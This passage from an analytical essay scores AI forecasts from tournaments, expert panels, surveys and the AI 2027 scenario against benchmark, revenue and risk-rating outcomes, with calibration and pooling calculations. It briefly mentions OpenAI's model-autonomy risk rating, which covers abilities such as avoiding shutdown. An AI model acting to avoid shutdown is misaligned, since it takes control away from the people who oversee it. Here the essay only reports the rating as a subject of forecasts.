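Participants could also give 80% intervals. The share of these intervals that contained the outcome was 87% for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 76% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench, an average of 81%. The share was 73% for public concern and 58% for revenue. Epoch AI revised the OSWorld result upwards after writing its analysis, so the 86% may be based on the earlier, lower score.

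These shares don't establish that the participants were calibrated. Seven outcomes are too few, the 149 intervals for RE-Bench all concern a single outcome, and fewer than half of the participants gave intervals. Still, the benchmark figures give no reason to widen these people's ranges in general. If their individual ranges are calibrated, a linear pool of them would be too wide, and the correction that suited the sixteen numeric questions in 2021 would make it worse. For revenue, by contrast, both a higher centre and wider ranges would have improved the forecasts.

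## Expert panels and surveys against outcomes

Anyone could join the online crowds on Metaculus and Hypermind. Other projects recruited AI specialists or people with strong forecasting records, and enough of their questions have resolved to show whether these recruits did better than the crowds.

### The tournament's first 38 answers

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions that now have answers. These questions concern weapons, energy and climate technology as well as AI.

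Participants badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. QuALITY is a test of reading long texts, and the Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
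| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the log score, the experts beat the superforecasters by an average of 1.5 points per question. Nobody could have known in 2022 that the experts would do better, but an equally weighted linear pool of the two groups would have scored an average of 0.9 points above the superforecasters and 0.6 below the experts on these four questions. Such a pool gives every outcome at least half the probability that the better group gave it, so it can never score more than 1 point below that group.

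No weighting of the two groups' forecasts would have made the Olympiad result look likely. Any weighted average lies between 2.3% and 8.6%, as does the geometric mean of odds, and extremizing either one, which moves it away from 50%, would have lowered it. Treating the groups as independent evidence can give a higher probability than either group's forecast. If both had started from 1%, multiplying the Bayes factors implied by their forecasts would give 18%. But participants had debated the same evidence for months, so there was little reason to treat the groups as independent.

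Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts may have been further off on both questions because they expected more of new technology in general, which would also explain why they were more accurate on AI. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations.

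Combining forecasts helped. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant, roughly the distance from the middle of a group to its 84th percentile. But it was no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat a forecast of no change. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen, which suits such formulas, so the comparison doesn't show that extending trends would have worked better for AI.

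### Accuracy and views on long-run risk

The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on long-run risk deserved more weight. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

A short calculation shows what this means for weighting by track record. If person i gives a probability p_i and gets a weight w_i, the weighted average is

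p̄ + r·s_p·(s_w/w̄),

where p̄ is the plain average, r is the correlation between weights and probabilities, s_p and s_w are their standard deviations, and w̄ is the average weight. Suppose the probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the weights vary by as much as their own average. A correlation of 0.1 then moves the combined forecast by only 2 points, and a correlation of zero leaves it where it was.

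Such weights also reduce the effective number of forecasters by a factor of 1 + (s_w/w̄)², which is 2 in this example. Weighting the tournament's extinction estimates by short-run accuracy would therefore have made them noisier but hardly higher or lower. It would have favoured neither the people worried about AI nor those who were not.

Skill at short-run forecasting may still be relevant to long-run questions despite this result. With 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 is hard to distinguish from chance, and 38 questions on several subjects are a poor measure of skill at forecasting AI.

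More questions resolve in 2030, and some could be more informative. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would multiply the odds in the experts' favour by nine, but a "no" would multiply the odds in the superforecasters' favour by only 0.99/0.91, or 1.09, so it would barely count against the experts.

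### What good medians leave open

The 421 people in the 2025 AI Digest survey forecast only one year ahead, and most of their median benchmark forecasts were much closer to the outcomes. Their median revenue forecast of $16 billion, however, was only about half the actual figure.

Epoch AI also reports forecasts for OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and 65% for model autonomy, which covers abilities such as avoiding shutdown. Both ratings rose. The median for chemical, biological and nuclear risks was 30%, but that rating also rose, from medium to high. Many respondents had doubted that AI models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. The Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too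 few to judge the forecasters' skill. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the year ended.

A median forecast can be accurate even when the ranges around it are wrong. The survey's median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. The median would also have been 40% if half of the respondents had said 10 ± 2% and the other half 70 ± 2%, but every individual range would have missed the outcome. It would have been 40% again if everyone had said 40 ± 35%, a range too wide to be useful. The survey's combined forecast was the median of the respondents' individual medians, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, so it had no range to test. Only the ranges that individuals chose to give can be checked, and on average about four-fifths of them contained the outcome.

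Ajeya Cotra, who came third overall, reviewed her survey answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated almost every benchmark except FrontierMath but predicted revenue of only $17 billion, nearly the same as the median. She had apparently multiplied the survey's outdated starting figure by an expected growth rate. Giving the best forecasters more weight would not have fixed this error, because it came from the questionnaire.

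As in the tournament, the two sides of the larger debate were about equally accurate. Respondents who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. The organisers repeated the survey for 2026, and those answers can't be fully scored until the year ends.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the largest continuing source of expert forecasts and surveys the same people repeatedly. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

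For many questions, panellists give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. Murphy and colleagues used these to build the forecast of an average expert, which is effectively a linear pool. Across questions, 49% of that forecast's variance came from the experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. A chart of only the experts' medians therefore omits about half of the variance, and the full forecast is about 1.4 times as wide as the spread of the medians.

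In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, panel member Todd (2026) compared the panel's forecasts and others with what had happened by October. The table adds two results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Question | Median forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
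| AI helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | Experts: 60% chance by 2040 | AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Formal validation of the Millennium Prize solution could take several years. If it holds, the experts' forecast did well as a yes-or-no prediction, because they thought this outcome more likely than not. The timing would be far more surprising, since a 60% chance over 15 years, at a constant yearly rate, implies only about a 6% chance in the first year. AI researchers in a December 2024 survey had expected such a result around 2054, and Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

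The time horizon forecasts show one cause of the errors. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest measured 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of December would require a doubling time of about seven months, which is close to METR's long-run trend. If the horizon instead doubled every 4.3 months, the faster rate METR had measured since 2023, it would reach almost 6 hours. Todd describes making the same mistake in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so many forecasts fell halfway between the two trends.

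These early results overstate how much the panel underestimated progress. A record score can pass a year-end forecast in May, but a forecast can't be shown to be too high until the year ends, so the forecasts that were too low are identified first. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

Repeated surveys of the same people can also show how they learn, which Sarma and colleagues suggest may help separate real updating from noise. In spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters again rated AI's likely impact by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Over nine months, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Among participants, 15% raised their rating by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. Many of the individual changes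 therefore cancelled out in the averages, which is what noise would produce.

By then the superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than the experts did. For example, their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. An analyst who had learned from the 2022 tournament to trust experts more on AI would have moved this forecast later, even though nearly all the recent evidence suggested an earlier date.

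### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario initially made the opposite error and predicted progress that was too fast. Published in April 2025, it described month by month how AI could automate its own development. The project later calculated, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development predicted to take 24 months would take about 37 months.

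Results for individual predictions varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the top SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in the project's original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the project's published curve, which contained an error.

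The estimated pace also depended on how the predictions were averaged. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The project preferred the category figures because it considers computing power less central to the pace of AI progress. Errors in the seven computing power predictions are probably also correlated, which is another reason not to count them as separate results.

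A scenario is a single path with no interval around it, so the grading can't show whether its authors were overconfident. Todd points out that the scenario was their most likely path and that their median was later. They therefore expected, on balance, that events would fall behind it.

Slowing the rest of the scenario to 65% of its original pace seemed natural in early 2026, but within months this correction looked too large. It had moved the start of the scenario's rapid final phase from 2027 to late 2027 at the earliest, or to mid-2028 after the project allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff. By September 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion, compared with the $38 billion the scenario had projected for the leading company, and estimates of overall progress had risen to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace.

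### When a revision counts against the old forecast

The project's own forecasts have moved repeatedly. Its members' expected dates became later during 2025. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI meets that definition if a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to program. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported little change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and felt "somewhat more confident". The large revision, which judged a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, came in November.

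A forecaster with a wide interval should expect to learn a lot, so a large revision alone is not a sign of overconfidence. If the forecasts are calibrated, the old variance equals the average new variance plus the variance of the revision. For example, if the standard deviation of an arrival date falls from 3 years to 2.8, the central date should typically move by √(3² − 2.8²), or 1.1 years. If the old standard deviation was only six months, a 1.1-year move would strongly suggest that it was too small.

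Probabilities have a similar limit. If a calibrated forecast reaches 50%, the event must happen in at least half of such cases, so a forecaster who starts at 23% has at most a 46% chance (0.23/0.50) of reaching 50%. The AI Futures Project's case is similar. According to a reader's comment on its blog, Kokotajlo had given a 23% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027. In November the project's authors gave estimates from 35% to 65%. A calibrated forecaster could easily make such a revision.

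Repeated revisions in one direction are more suspicious, since a forecaster who could predict the next revision should already have made it. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median date for advanced AI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020, and 2027 by the end of 2022. The exact milestone varied, and the project inferred the earliest medians from single probabilities. Since 2022, his median has moved in both directions.

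The clearest evidence of overconfidence comes from comparing the project's forecast of the speedup from AI with METR's later estimate. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9 times, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI. This implies a speedup from AI alone of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times. Lifland and colleagues note that less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

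Either the model's range was too narrow, something unlikely happened, or METR's estimate is too high. The estimate is uncertain. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives METR's 95% interval for the total speedup as 1.5 to 2.8, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3.

Suppose the August forecast had a median of 1.2 and gave exactly 4% probability to values above 1.7, and that METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is a 90% interval. Inverse-variance weighting on the logarithmic scale then puts AI's contribution at about 1.4, not 1.7. If the August forecast's true error was 1.5 times the stated error, the combined figure rises to 1.6. The size of the revision therefore depends on how much the analyst still trusts the August interval.

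Lifland and colleagues ran their model with the speedup set to 1.7, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on data about Anthropic.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's finding concerns only the automation of AI research and provides no evidence about the next step, from superhuman researchers to AI that surpasses experts in every field. That step might require data that can only come from the outside world. If Tadepalli is right, the finding justifies a larger revision for the first milestone than for the second. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the speedup.

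*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists many other people who changed their forecasts in November in response to the same METR report. If METR's estimate is too high, all of those revisions went too far. An analyst who averaged them as independent opinions would count one measurement many times.

### What better pooling could not have fixed

Some of these errors could have been reduced at the time. Giving more weight to the recent trend would have improved LEAP's forecasts of time horizons, and checking the starting figure would have improved the revenue forecasts. Moving every AI forecast towards faster progress would have helped in the tournament and on LEAP, but it would have made the 2025 forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and the first year of *AI 2027* worse.

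The Olympiad forecasts needed to allow for the possibility that everyone was wrong in the same way. Suppose the superforecasters had put a 20% chance on having collectively misjudged the pace of AI, and had thought gold had a 50% chance in that case. Their forecast would have risen from 2.3% to 0.8 × 2.3% + 0.2 × 50%, or 11.8%. Gold would still have been unlikely under this forecast, but its log score would have been 2.4 points better. Had AI systems failed to win gold, its score would have been only 0.15 points worse. The allowance improves the expected score if the true chance of gold was above about 6%.

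The revenue forecast shows that a large panel gives little protection against shared error. If the 317 respondents' medians had a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, treating them as independent would give a 95% interval for their average of $15.1 billion to $16.9 billion. Adding an error shared by all respondents, with a standard deviation of 0.25, would widen the interval to between $10 billion and $26 billion. The outcome of $30.4 billion is still outside the wider interval, but much closer to it.

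The size of such an allowance has to come from how far combined forecasts missed on earlier questions, not from the spread of answers to one question. For the four benchmarks in the 2025 survey with percentage scores, the median forecast's typical error was about 0.65 in log odds. That figure is rough because it rests on only four results, but it implies that a one-year forecast of 60% should have a 95% range of about 30% to 84%, however many people contributed. Around the start of 2026, Cotra expected a FrontierMath score of perhaps 80% by the end of the year. The same allowance would have given that forecast a range of 53% to 93%, but the best score had already reached 94% by September.
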